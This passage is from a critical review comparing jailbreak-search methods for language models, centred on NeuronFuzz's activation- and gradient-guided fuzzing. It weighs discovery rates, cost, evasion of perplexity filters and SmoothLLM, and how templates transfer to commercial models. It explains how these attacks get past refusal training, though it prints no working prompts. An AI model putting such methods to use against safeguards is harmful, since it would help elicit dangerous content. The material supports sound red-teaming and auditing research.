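| Guided by coverage | 6 | 11 | 19 | 24 | 32 |
| Random selection | 2 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

The paper doesn't make clear whether these numbers are cumulative. If they aren't, the guided search succeeded with 64% of its prompts in the last round, compared with 24% for random selection. If they are, it succeeded with about 13% of its prompts over all rounds, compared with 5%. In that case, the guided search found 6, 5, 8, 5 and 8 new successes per round, so it was better than random selection but barely improved as it went on.

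The first-round gap of six successes to two is probably due to luck in GPT-4's rewriting. It can't be due to coverage, because both searches appear to have started from the same five prompts, and the choice of the next seed affects only the prompts written after it. If the counts are cumulative, leaving out the first round leaves 26 successes against 10, with 200 prompts each. That is still a clear advantage for coverage, but all the prompts descend from five originals, so one especially productive line of descent could account for much of it.

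In both searches, GPT-4 rewrote the selected prompts, so changes could accumulate whether or not coverage guided the selection. This is a strength that NeuronFuzz's comparison may lack. The experiment can't show how coverage compares with response labels, because neither search used the responses to choose its next seed.

### Coverage compared with harmless noise

Ren and colleagues ran larger experiments on a different problem, testing language models on tasks such as news classification, sentiment analysis, translation and summarisation. In classification, an adversarial sample is a text with a slight change, for example a misspelling or a synonym, that makes the model change a correct answer.

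They first tested whether coverage changes because the model makes an error or just because the text is altered. They started with 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly, then added either 5,000 adversarial versions or 5,000 versions with similar alterations that left the answer unchanged. Zhou and colleagues' jailbreak comparison lacked a control like this second group.

Adversarial samples added hardly any more coverage than harmless noise. Ren and colleagues report a difference of 0.32%, but they also give 0.28% in their results section, and the figures in their table average about 0.23 percentage points. In the table, adversarial samples raised the coverage measures by an average of 4.8 points and noise by 4.6, so about 95% of the increase would have occurred without any errors. The difference was statistically significant for many of the measures, so it is probably real, but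 it is too small to help a tester tell an error from an ordinary new input.

The team then used coverage to guide a fuzzer that replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses and repeated words. Each version of the fuzzer generated 10,000 texts. The guided versions put a text back in the queue for further mutation if it raised the chosen measure.

| Feedback for classification tasks | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 | Gain over random mutation |
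|---|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 0.15 points |
| Activations above or below the normal range | 1,815 | 2.26 points |
| Activations above the normal range | 1,801 | 2.12 points |
| All three | 2,045 | 4.56 points |

The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 4.56%, but its introduction gives 3.35%. The results support the abstract's figure, and none of the classification results matches 3.35%. The gain is 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more adversarial texts, and it requires all three measures together. Plain neuron coverage, the measure closest to the one in the example above, gained only 0.15 points, well within the range of chance.

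Even the 4.56-point gain may not come entirely from the information in the activations. The paper describes its baseline as random mutation of the original texts, while the guided versions can mutate a text again after it has raised coverage. A text with several alterations is more likely to be misclassified, whatever its effect on the neurons. Using all three measures also makes it easier for a text to qualify for further mutation, since an increase in any one is enough. A baseline that randomly chose the same number of texts for further mutation would show how much the coverage information contributed.

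Calculating all three guidance measures added about four and a half minutes on the classification tasks and just over two hours on the generation tasks. Ren and colleagues note that larger batches or better hardware could reduce this time.

The studies seem to disagree about how useful coverage is, but they measured different things.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of the search | An answer to a harmful request | A wrong classification, or a worse translation or summary |
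| Models | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Models fine-tuned for each task, including BERT and T5 |
| Changes to the input | Rewriting by GPT-4 | Small changes to words |
| Where they read activations | Last token of the prompt | Average over all input tokens |
| Baseline | Random choice of the next seed | Random mutation of the original texts |
| Inputs per method | 250 | 10,000 |

Zhou and colleagues' experiment is closer to jailbreak fuzzing, but it is too small to give a reliable estimate of the benefit. Ren and colleagues have far more data, but a misspelling that changes a news category is a different kind of failure from a role-play that gets a harmful answer. GPT-4's rewrites can also vary much more than synonym replacements, so there may be a wider range of prompts to select from using coverage. Ren and colleagues leave deliberate manipulation of prompts to future work.

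Their evidence is stronger for using coverage to measure how varied a set of tests is. They compared a diverse set of texts with sets made mostly of near-copies, and coverage ranked them in the expected order in 26 of 33 classification settings. It also detected a better balance between categories in 30 of 33. A fuzzer guided by the alarm score could end up with many versions of the same template, all with low scores. Coverage might help the fuzzer choose a more varied selection from them, even if coverage is a poor guide to which ones will work.

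## Head-to-head comparisons with black-box fuzzing and gradient attacks

The ablations varied one part of NeuronFuzz at a time. Xu and colleagues also compared NeuronFuzz with LLM-Fuzzer, PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG on 100 payloads and five models. The tools differ in their mutators and budgets as well as their feedback, so the results compare whole methods rather than feedback signals alone.

### The signal behind each method

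LLM-Fuzzer and PAIR both use the response text as feedback. LLM-Fuzzer, the revised GPTFuzzer, reduces each response to success or failure. PAIR's attacker, a second language model, receives the whole response along with a judge's assessment. It can therefore use details that a success-or-failure label omits, such as the target model's stated reason for refusing, but this helps only if the refusal contains more than a stock phrase.

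AutoDAN and GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) instead use the likelihood of an agreeable opening. If the prompt is $x$ and the opening phrase consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, both methods try to reduce

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If the chance of the agreeable opening is 1 in 100,000 for one refused prompt and 1 in 100 for another, the losses are 11.5 and 4.6, so the search ranks the second prompt higher. Calculating each loss takes only one pass through the model, because the tester supplies the phrase instead of waiting for the model to write it.

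AutoDAN uses the loss only to rank candidates. It keeps a population of readable prompts and makes new ones by recombining and altering the best. GCG also uses the gradient of the loss to find token replacements that might reduce it, then tests a large sample of them. It changes only the tokens in a string attached to the request, and this string usually ends up as gibberish.

Subspace Rerouting replaces the target phrase with target activations. It isn't part of Xu's comparison, but it is the closest relative of NeuronFuzz among gradient attacks. Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, adapted GCG's search to a new loss:

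$$\text{loss} = \sum_k \alpha_k\, d_k(e_k, E_k)$$

Here $e_k$ is the activations at one chosen point in the model, $E_k$ is the region the search should move them into, $d_k$ is their distance from that region, and $\alpha_k$ is the weight of that point. In the most successful version, each region is the harmless side of a linear probe trained on the last token's hidden state. Like GCG, the method uses the gradient to propose replacement tokens, whereas NeuronFuzz uses it only to choose positions and has a language model choose the wording.

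### Results on five models

| Discovery rate | NeuronFuzz | LLM-Fuzzer | PAIR | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 97% | 81% | 86% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 100% | 93% | 94% | 47% | 19% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 76% | 49% | 37% | 21% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 96% | 48% | 43% | 19% | 0% |

On the first three models, NeuronFuzz led its best rival by at most six points, which is weak evidence given 100 payloads and one reported result per method. Its leads of 27 points on Gemma-4-E4B and 48 on GPT-OSS-20B are too large to be chance. Templates rarely succeed on these two models, so the results fit the claim that yes-or-no feedback fails when successes are rare.

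PAIR fits that claim less well, because it reads whole responses but found fewer jailbreaks than LLM-Fuzzer on both difficult models. Its smaller budget may be the reason.

The next table gives the average number of responses per discovery, followed by the average time in seconds.

| Responses / seconds | NeuronFuzz | LLM-Fuzzer | PAIR | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0 / 61.8 | 183.9 / 106.8 | 17.8 / 53.7 | 22.3 / 541.6 | 1.0 / 634.1 |
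| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 / 50.7 | 214.7 / 97.7 | 17.2 / 51.4 | 31.8 / 557.2 | 1.0 / 621.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 1.0 / 64.1 | 179.6 / 114.5 | 15.6 / 43.4 | 14.7 / 470.3 | 1.0 / 587.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.0 / 56.3 | 243.6 / 124.7 | 22.3 / 58.5 | 53.8 / 635.1 | 1.0 / 612.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.0 / 72.5 | 304.1 / 133.6 | 18.6 / 44.7 | 45.2 / 725.2 | – |

PAIR took less time per discovery than NeuronFuzz on Gemma-3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, though the paper's text mentions only the last two. GCG generates as few responses as NeuronFuzz but takes around ten times as long.

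### Why an agreeable opening is a poor proxy

GCG succeeded on more than 90% of payloads on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B but on only 19% on DeepSeek-R1-14B. PAIR and LLM-Fuzzer both exceeded 90% on DeepSeek's model, so it isn't especially hard to jailbreak. Unlike the other two models, it writes out its reasoning before it answers.

A loss measured on the opening words covers none of that reasoning, in which the model can reconsider the request and decide against it. Let $A$ mean that the response opens agreeably and $H$ that it contains a harmful answer. Then

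$$P(H) = P(A)\,P(H \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(H \mid \text{not } A)$$

GCG and AutoDAN are designed to raise $P(A)$. If they raise it from 1% to 90%, but only one in ten agreeable openings leads to a harmful answer, the first term reaches only 9%.

An agreeable opening leads to harmful answers much more often on some reasoning models than on others. In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026), a fixed agreeable opening did so in 19% of cases on DeepSeek V4 Flash and 78% on Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

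The problem also affects models that don't reason first. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran GCG on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 and labelled 800 responses by hand. They counted a response as a success only if it was complete, realistic and on topic, and about 90% of each model's responses failed. Llama-2 mostly refused outright. Gemma-2 rarely refused but nearly always gave an answer that was incomplete or didn't do what was asked.

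As the loss fell, outright refusals became less common, but empty and evasive answers replaced them, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. Zhu and colleagues then forced the models to start with the target phrase, which is equivalent to a loss of zero. The refusals disappeared, but many responses still failed, so a better search for the same phrase couldn't have fixed the problem.

When the team chose target openings that each model would readily write and follow with a full answer, GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from around 15% to between 70% and 80%, depending on the setup. This weakens the case for activations somewhat, because part of GCG's poor performance comes from a badly chosen target rather than from the use of output probabilities.

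Model reasoning can't explain all of GCG's failures in Xu's comparison either. The team turned reasoning off by default on models that allow it to be disabled, including Gemma-4-E4B, where GCG still reached only 28%.

### Activations as the target of a gradient search

Winninger and colleagues provide a closer comparison between the two kinds of target, because the search in their method, Subspace Rerouting, comes from GCG. They tested it against nanoGCG, a public implementation of GCG, on four small models. One version of their method used linear probes, and another used a single refusal direction, the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless prompts.

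| Attack success | Probe target | Direction target | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 91% | 95% | 85% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 88% | 53% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 84% | 54% | 53% |

The probe version won by a wide margin on three of the four models. Its lead over the direction version is hard to explain, because the probes' weights point in nearly the same direction as the refusal direction. Winninger and colleagues suspect that their choice of loss function caused the gap. If they are right, searches that use the same activations can perform very differently depending on how they convert those activations into a score.

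A search can meet such a target without jailbreaking the model. In a further experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, a search aimed at one middle layer moved the activations there to the harmless side of the probe, but later layers moved them back and the model refused every time. Adding a late layer as a second target raised success to 54%, and adding a third layer between the two raised it to 100%. NeuronFuzz draws its neurons from across the network, which should make it harder to satisfy the score by changing activations at only one depth.

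The probes' training data caused another kind of failure. Its harmful examples were mostly about hacking, so some prompts scored well on the probe by steering the model towards programming. When asked about bombs, the models then wrote Python classes named "Bomb". A judge reading the response would easily catch this, but the probe's score counted it as progress.

Subspace Rerouting can be very fast because a pass can stop at the last layer that the loss uses. Some attacks needed only a third of the model, and on Llama-3.2-1B the search could succeed in 14 seconds. NeuronFuzz can't save time this way if some of its selected neurons are in the final layers. The models in Winninger's study had at most about three billion parameters, so the speed and success rates may not hold for a model like GPT-OSS-20B.

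### What a discovery costs

On Llama-3.1-8B, NeuronFuzz used one response, compared with 215 for LLM-Fuzzer. That is over 99% fewer, but the time fell by only 48%, partly because prefill and gradient calculations also take time.

The time saved per candidate can be estimated by dividing NeuronFuzz's total time by its number of candidates and LLM-Fuzzer's total time by its number of responses, as the table does. NeuronFuzz runs 20 iterations for each payload and keeps eight new candidates for each template it mutates, or 160 candidates if it mutates one template per iteration. Both results include the time each method spends on its other steps. The last column shows how many discoveries NeuronFuzz must make before its time savings over LLM-Fuzzer offset the time spent building the probe.

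| Model | LLM-Fuzzer, seconds per response | NeuronFuzz, seconds per candidate | Time to build the probe | Discoveries to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.58 | 0.39 | 22 min 38 s | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.32 | 17 min 13 s | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.64 | 0.40 | 16 min 58 s | 20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.51 | 0.35 | 14 min 39 s | 13 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.44 | 0.45 | 21 min 10 s | 21 |

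By this estimate, a NeuronFuzz candidate takes about 30% less time than an LLM-Fuzzer response on Llama-3.1-8B, and the rest of the saving comes from trying fewer candidates. On GPT-OSS-20B, the two take about the same time. If NeuronFuzz also scored all 64 seed templates for each payload, its estimated time per candidate would be lower, because the same total time would cover more candidates. LLM-Fuzzer's short time per response suggests that it processed many responses together.

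The last column divides the time taken to build the probe by the time saved per discovery. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe took 1,033 seconds to build and saves 97.7 − 50.7 = 47 seconds per discovery, so the build time is recovered after about 22 discoveries. A developer who tests a model on hundreds of payloads would soon recover that time. Against PAIR, the saving on Llama-3.1-8B is only 0.7 seconds per discovery, so recovery would take nearly 1,500 discoveries.

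All these times leave out payloads on which the method failed. If $d$ is the discovery rate, $t_s$ the average time of a successful search and $t_f$ that of a failed one, then

$$\text{total time per discovery} = t_s + \frac{1-d}{d}\,t_f$$

NeuronFuzz runs its whole budget whether or not it succeeds, so a failed search ($t_f$) should take about as long as a successful one ($t_s$). On GPT-OSS-20B this gives 72.5 / 0.96, or about 76 seconds per discovery. A failed PAIR search uses up all its attempts, so it must take longer than the average successful one. Even if it took the same 44.7 seconds, PAIR would need 44.7 / 0.43, or about 104 seconds per discovery. PAIR is therefore slower on this model when failed searches are included. On DeepSeek-R1-14B, PAIR fails so rarely that it is probably still faster, at about 59 seconds against NeuronFuzz's 64 if time grows in proportion to the number of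 responses.

NeuronFuzz could probably be faster too. If its early iterations bring most of the improvement, as they did in the search for shared templates, checking one extra response halfway through might let many searches stop there.

### How fair was the comparison?

The methods had very different search budgets. For each payload, PAIR sent at most 90 prompts and LLM-Fuzzer ran 500 rounds of mutation, while AutoDAN could rank 25,600 candidates and GCG 256,000. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because measuring the likelihood of a short phrase, as AutoDAN and GCG do, takes much less computation than generating and judging a response. A limit on computing time would have been fairer. At its average speed on GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR would use up its 90 prompts in less than four minutes, while each successful AutoDAN search took about twelve.

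The helper models also differed. PAIR used Mixtral-8x7B, a 2023 model, to write its prompts. LLM-Fuzzer used the much newer GPT-5.4 mini, and NeuronFuzz used a fill-in-the-blank model with only 149 million parameters. A stronger attacker model might have improved PAIR's results. NeuronFuzz's success with such a small helper counts in its favour, since most of the guidance must have come from the target model.

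LLM-Fuzzer's response counts are hard to explain. Before any mutation, the 64 seed templates had a reported success rate of 36% on Gemma-3-4B. The paper calls this a discovery rate but says it covers all 6,400 seed-payload combinations. The figure is also close to the 39% success rate of single candidates in the earlier probing test. If 36% of the combinations worked and the successes were spread evenly, sending the seeds unchanged would produce a jailbreak after about three responses, but LLM-Fuzzer needed 184 starting from the same seeds.

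The successes may have been concentrated on a few payloads, or the count may include responses that a shared search generated for other payloads. Xu and colleagues don't report how long it would take to try the seeds in turn. On the easier models, that might have been quicker than every method in the comparison, but it wouldn't have helped on GPT-OSS-20B, where the seed templates had a 0% success rate.

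Xu's team built NeuronFuzz and also ran all the rival methods, so it had more practice with its own tool than with the others. It used the released implementations and mostly kept their original search procedures. Two of its results on GPT-OSS-20B can be roughly checked against other studies. *TrailBlazer* (Yoon, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that PAIR succeeded on 46.8% of requests with 17.8 queries per success, compared with 43% and 18.6 in Xu's study. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025), GCG succeeded on 4.0% of safety-related prompts with a much smaller budget than in Xu's study, where it succeeded on 0%. These studies used different requests and a different judge, so the close match for PAIR may be partly luck, but neither result suggests that Xu's team weakened the rival methods on GPT-OSS-20B, where NeuronFuzz's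 lead is largest.

GCG's results vary much more in other papers. According to *Sockpuppetting* (2026), published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B range from 23.7% to 88%. Xu's 91% on Llama-3.1-8B is also far above the roughly 10% that Zhu and colleagues found on Llama-3.1. Part of this gap could come from different definitions of success, because Zhu's team rejected incomplete answers that a guard model might still flag as unsafe. If so, some of NeuronFuzz's successes might not count under the stricter standard.

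### Handling sparse feedback from outside the model

Black-box methods can exceed LLM-Fuzzer's 48% on GPT-OSS-20B. Yoon and colleagues report 85.3% for TrailBlazer, which reads only responses. Their requests and judge differ from Xu's, so the gap between 85.3% and NeuronFuzz's 96% doesn't measure how much activations help. Still, TrailBlazer's result suggests that NeuronFuzz's 48-point lead over LLM-Fuzzer overstates the benefit of using activations.

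TrailBlazer extends RLbreaker, an earlier attack in which a reinforcement-learning agent repeatedly chooses one of five ways to rewrite a template. A helper model carries out the rewrite and the target responds. The reward compares the response with a reference answer that a model without safety training gave to the same request. If $u$ and $\hat{u}$ are embeddings of the response and the reference answer, the reward is their cosine similarity:

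$$r = \frac{u \cdot \hat{u}}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert \hat{u} \rVert}$$

This reward is a continuous number, so two failed responses can receive different values. RLbreaker already used it but succeeded on only 4.5% of requests on GPT-OSS-20B. Its agent chose each rewrite based only on the current prompt.

TrailBlazer gives the agent a record of its last few attempts. The record contains each earlier prompt, the rewrite chosen, the reward, and four features of the response: length, toxicity, how predictable the wording was, and whether it was a refusal. An attention step gives more weight to the attempts that seem most relevant to the current prompt.

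| Version | Llama-3.2-11B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| RLbreaker | 37.2% | 4.5% |
| With a record of past attempts | 60.3% | 74.8% |
| With the record and attention | 95.5% | 85.3% |

All three versions use the same reward and the same available rewrites, so the record accounts for most of the gain on GPT-OSS-20B. Yoon and colleagues think methods without a memory get stuck on that model, repeating approaches it has already refused. NeuronFuzz's search tree also serves as a memory because it keeps failed templates, so some of its advantage over response-based fuzzers may come from this memory rather than from the source of its feedback.

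TrailBlazer needs far more preparation than NeuronFuzz. Training its agent for Llama-3.2-11B took about 6.4 hours, or about 156 seconds for each of the roughly 149 requests on which it then succeeded. Preparing NeuronFuzz's probe for Llama-3.1-8B took ten seconds per discovery, averaged over 100 discoveries. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different hardware. TrailBlazer's average of 21.8 queries per success on GPT-OSS-20B also excludes the responses it needed for training.

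The agent's results also depend on the requests. Without retraining, it succeeded on 54.1% of requests from HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests, against GPT-OSS-20B. On Llama-3.2-11B, the team used a longer record than on the other models to improve performance. They report no separate set of requests used to choose that length, so the 95.5% may be somewhat optimistic.

FlipAttack, one of the simplest methods in the same study, disguises each request with a fixed prompt. The team resent that prompt after every failure, without using feedback to change it. This succeeded on 51.9% of requests on GPT-OSS-20B, slightly more than PAIR. Beating PAIR and LLM-Fuzzer on this model is therefore easier than it first seems.

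### Readability and other trade-offs

Readable prompts are more useful to a tester, who can see what kind of wording the model is vulnerable to. They are also harder to filter out. A perplexity filter rejects text to which a reference language model assigns low probability. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut GCG's discovery rate from 91% to 6%, but NeuronFuzz's only from 100% to 95% and LLM-Fuzzer's from 97% to 90%.

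Xu and colleagues attribute NeuronFuzz's resilience to its small, fluent edits, which they contrast with the larger changes that AutoDAN, PAIR and LLM-Fuzzer make. But AutoDAN lost only three points under the filter. Under SmoothLLM, a defence that tests several randomly altered copies of a prompt, AutoDAN and NeuronFuzz both kept about 71% of their discoveries. NeuronFuzz's edits also aren't always fluent, as the paper's examples include misspelt words and mismatched brackets.

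Like GCG, Subspace Rerouting mostly produces odd strings. But when it could change only a few tokens, about a third of its additions on Llama-3.2-1B contained understandable phrases.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per candidate | Setup | Readability | What the signal misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Fuzzer | Responses | A response, a verdict and a rewrite by a helper model | Seed templates and a judge | High | Differences between failures |
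| PAIR | Responses | A response, an assessment and a new prompt from the attacker | An attacker model and a judge | High | Progress that doesn't show in the wording of a refusal |
| TrailBlazer | Responses | A response, a reward and a rewrite by a helper model | Hours of training for each target, plus reference answers | High | Harmful answers unlike the reference |
| AutoDAN | Token probabilities | One pass to measure the opening, plus occasional responses | Starting prompts and a target phrase | High | Everything after the opening |
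| GCG | Weights and gradients | Very low, but the search tests huge numbers of candidates | A target phrase | Very low | Everything after the opening |
| Subspace Rerouting | Weights, activations and gradients | Part of a pass if the chosen layers are early | Labelled prompts and a probe or direction | Usually low | Layers it doesn't read, and whether the answer fits the request |
| NeuronFuzz | Weights, activations and gradients | One prefill pass, plus a gradient for each template it mutates | 15–23 minutes per model, plus labelled prompts and seed templates | Fairly high, with some errors | Refusal that doesn't depend on the harm signal, and the content of the answer |

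## Transfer studies: models whose activations the tester cannot read

A tester needs a model's activations and gradients to run NeuronFuzz on it. A developer has both, and Xu and colleagues assume that an authorised outside auditor could have them too. Anyone else has to run the search on a surrogate, an open model whose activations they can read, and then send the resulting templates to the target through its ordinary interface. The templates will work on the target only if the two models share weaknesses.

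### Who gets to look inside

Auditors rarely have the access to activations that NeuronFuzz needs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluators can often only query a model and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls access to internals "currently highly limited" and says that outside access depends on the developer's discretion. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) says that developers won't grant access to internals because it could expose trade secrets.

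Outside evaluators also have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4, but evaluators with early access may still see only a model's outputs.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) points out that for a developer's own evaluators, the Code lists activations and gradients, where appropriate, as part of adequate access. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo is itself an outside evaluator, so it has a stake in the question. Its argument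 is about detecting deception rather than jailbreaks, but the same access would let an auditor run NeuronFuzz.

Partial access might not be enough. Charnock and colleagues distinguish grey-box access, which can include some hidden activations or token probabilities, from white-box access, which adds gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model. With suitable grey-box access, an auditor could rank candidates by their alarm scores but couldn't use gradients to choose which words to change. In the ablation on GPT-OSS-20B, the discovery rate was 21% without gradients and 99% with them. Documents also define the access tiers differently, and *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that everyone adopt the same ones.

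A developer wouldn't have to hand over the weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an interface that gives evaluators analytical signals while keeping the parameters inside protected hardware. For NeuronFuzz, such an interface could return one alarm score per prompt and one sensitivity value per token. Even these values might leak information about the model, since Charnock and colleagues cite work that inferred details of a model's architecture from token probabilities alone.

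### Templates from two open models

To test transfer, Xu and colleagues searched for shared templates on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, using the average of the two models' alarm scores as feedback. They then sent the templates unchanged to 14 other models. The template with the lowest alarm score succeeded on an average of 69.6% of requests on the eight models they ran locally and 44.1% on the six they reached through an API. Without a template, no model complied with more than 8% of the requests.

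Three of the eight local models (DeepSeek-R1-14B, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B) were source models elsewhere in the study, but not for these templates. The other five also average 69.6%, so including these three doesn't raise the average.

| Model reached through an API | Lowest-scoring template | At least one of five templates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 85.2% | 98.2% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 66.8% | 95.6% |
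| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 53.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 24.6% | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Grok-4.5 | 17.2% | 28.6% |

The average of 44.1% describes none of these models well, because three are above 50% and three are below 25%. The two Gemini models are 60 points apart. Age doesn't explain the split, because Gemini-2.5-Pro is the oldest of the six but LongCat-2.0 is one of the newest. The team calls all six proprietary, which is probably wrong for the two DeepSeek models, since DeepSeek usually publishes its weights. A tester with enough hardware might not need a surrogate for those two.

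Using five templates helps less than one might expect on the resistant models. If each succeeded independently on 17.2% of requests to Grok-4.5, at least one would succeed on 61% of them, but the actual figure is 28.6%. Either the other four are much weaker or all five tend to work on the same requests, as near-copies of one template would. Xu and colleagues also sampled responses with some randomness, so sending one template five times might have produced part of the gain.

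The team repeated each test five times, and the results typically varied by only a few points. This variation measures the randomness of the responses, but not how much the results would change if the team reran the search and got different templates.

A bigger gap is that NeuronFuzz doesn't compare its templates with others on the API models. It starts from public jailbreaks but doesn't report how well the unaltered ones work on those models, and it doesn't test templates from LLM-Fuzzer on them either. The results are therefore good evidence that models from different developers share weaknesses, but they can't show that activation feedback finds more transferable templates than response feedback does.

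On the three local models with known seed results, the seed templates had reported success rates of 18% (DeepSeek-R1-14B), 36% (Gemma-3-4B) and 4% (Gemma-4-E4B), while the transferred template reached 79.0%, 85.8% and 43.8%. The search seems to have improved the templates even for models it never used. But the seed figures apparently average over 64 templates, and the best seed template could have scored much higher.

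The templates also worked on other requests. On HarmBench, they averaged 67.0% over four models, one of which was a source model. Without the source model, the average was 61.3%, almost the same as the 62.2% for the same three targets on the original requests.

Xu and colleagues also tried the templates on five models that accept images. When the harmful request was in the image, the success rate rose from 1.6% to 64.4%. When the task was to describe an unsafe image, it rose from 3.6% to 74.8%. The second result is harder to interpret because at least one of the seed templates demands offensive language, and a guard model could flag that language regardless of what the image shows.

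### Choosing the surrogate

The team chose its two source models after comparing nine options on three targets. Llama-3.1-8B is a source in some rows and a target in others, so only the first two columns always measure transfer.

| Source models | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 41% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 37% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 38% | 16% | 38% |
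| Gemma-4-E4B | 34% | 21% | 39% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16% | 32% | 43% |
| Llama + GPT-OSS | 68% | 57% | 65% |
| Llama + Gemma-3 | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| GPT-OSS + Gemma-3 | 61% | 37% | 57% |
| Llama + GPT-OSS + Gemma-3 | 29% | 14% | 31% |

A shared developer or a similar design didn't guarantee good transfer. DeepSeek-R1-14B was the worst single source for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Llama-3.1-8B was the best.

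The best pair beat the better of its two members by 15 points on Qwen and 16 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A template that lowers the alarm score on two models is less likely to depend on a quirk of one, which would explain the gain. But the searches on pairs also ran longer, up to 200 steps compared with about 20 for single models, and the paper reports one result per option. Qwen and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are also among the 14 transfer targets, so the team chose its sources partly by their success on models it later reported. Excluding those two targets changes the averages only slightly, to 69.9% and 42.3%.

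Adding a third source model cut the success rate to less than half that of the best pair, even with a limit of 500 steps. Xu and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signals. They report that the joint score fluctuated during the search and that the mutations derived from the three models' gradients were less consistent.

The last column suggests that the problem began before transfer. Llama-3.1-8B was one of the three sources, yet the templates succeeded on only 31% of its requests, compared with 67% when it was the only source and a reported 25% for the seeds. This search failed to optimise for three models at once, so the result doesn't show that templates optimised on three models are less portable.

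Conflict between the models is a plausible reason, but every pair drawn from the same three models worked reasonably well. If two of them had strongly conflicted, that pair should have done worse too. Averaging may be part of the problem. Suppose one candidate lowers Gemma-3's score from 0.90 to 0.30 and leaves the other two models at 0.99. A second candidate leaves Gemma-3 at 0.90 and lowers the other two to 0.80. The averages are 0.76 and 0.83, so the search ranks the first candidate higher, even though the second made progress on two models.

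To test whether conflict between the source models explains the collapse in success, the team could record how each source ranks the same candidates and word positions. If it does, the rankings should agree less with three sources than with two, and the search should stall when agreement drops. As a control, the team could replace the third source with a second probe trained on one of the first two models. The rankings from that model's two probes should mostly agree, so if success still collapsed, something other than conflict between models would be responsible. All the searches should have the same number of steps and be repeated several times.

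### Two other uses of a surrogate

*Activation-Guided Local Editing for Jailbreaking Attacks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AGILE, which rewrites the request itself in two stages. A language model first rephrases the request to fit an invented scenario. The second stage edits individual words, guided by two classifiers that read the source model's hidden states. One classifier predicts refusal with about 90% accuracy and the other recognises malicious requests with about 99%, which fits the earlier finding that harm is easier to detect from activations than refusal is.

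The team optimised prompts for 200 HarmBench requests on Llama-3-8B, where 76.0% succeeded, and then sent them to 12 other models. The success rate was between 62.0% and 79.0% on the eight open models, including three with at least 70 billion parameters. It varied much more on the closed models and DeepSeek-V3.

| Target | AGILE | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.5% |
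| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 57.5% | 63.0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 12.0% | 11.5% |

ReNeLLM also rewrites requests and places them in scenarios, but it doesn't use activations. It averages 47.5% on these four models, close to AGILE's 50.8%, so much of AGILE's transfer may come from the rewriting. AGILE's ablations are consistent with this, since on the models tested, the first stage, which uses no activations, brought most of the gain and the guided edits added less. A direct test would measure how well the prompts transfer before the edits, but Wang and colleagues don't report this.

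TriageFuzz, the fuzzer in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026), gets feedback from the target throughout its search, whereas NeuronFuzz's transferred templates were finished before they were tried on any target. TriageFuzz reads an attention head in a surrogate, Llama-3.1-8B, to estimate which words of a prompt contribute most to refusal. Another model rewrites those parts, and the fuzzer sends the new versions to the target. If all of them fail, it uses a probe on the surrogate to choose which to develop further.

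| Success within 25 queries | TriageFuzz | PAIR | GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 94.0% | 74.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 61.5% | 5.0% |
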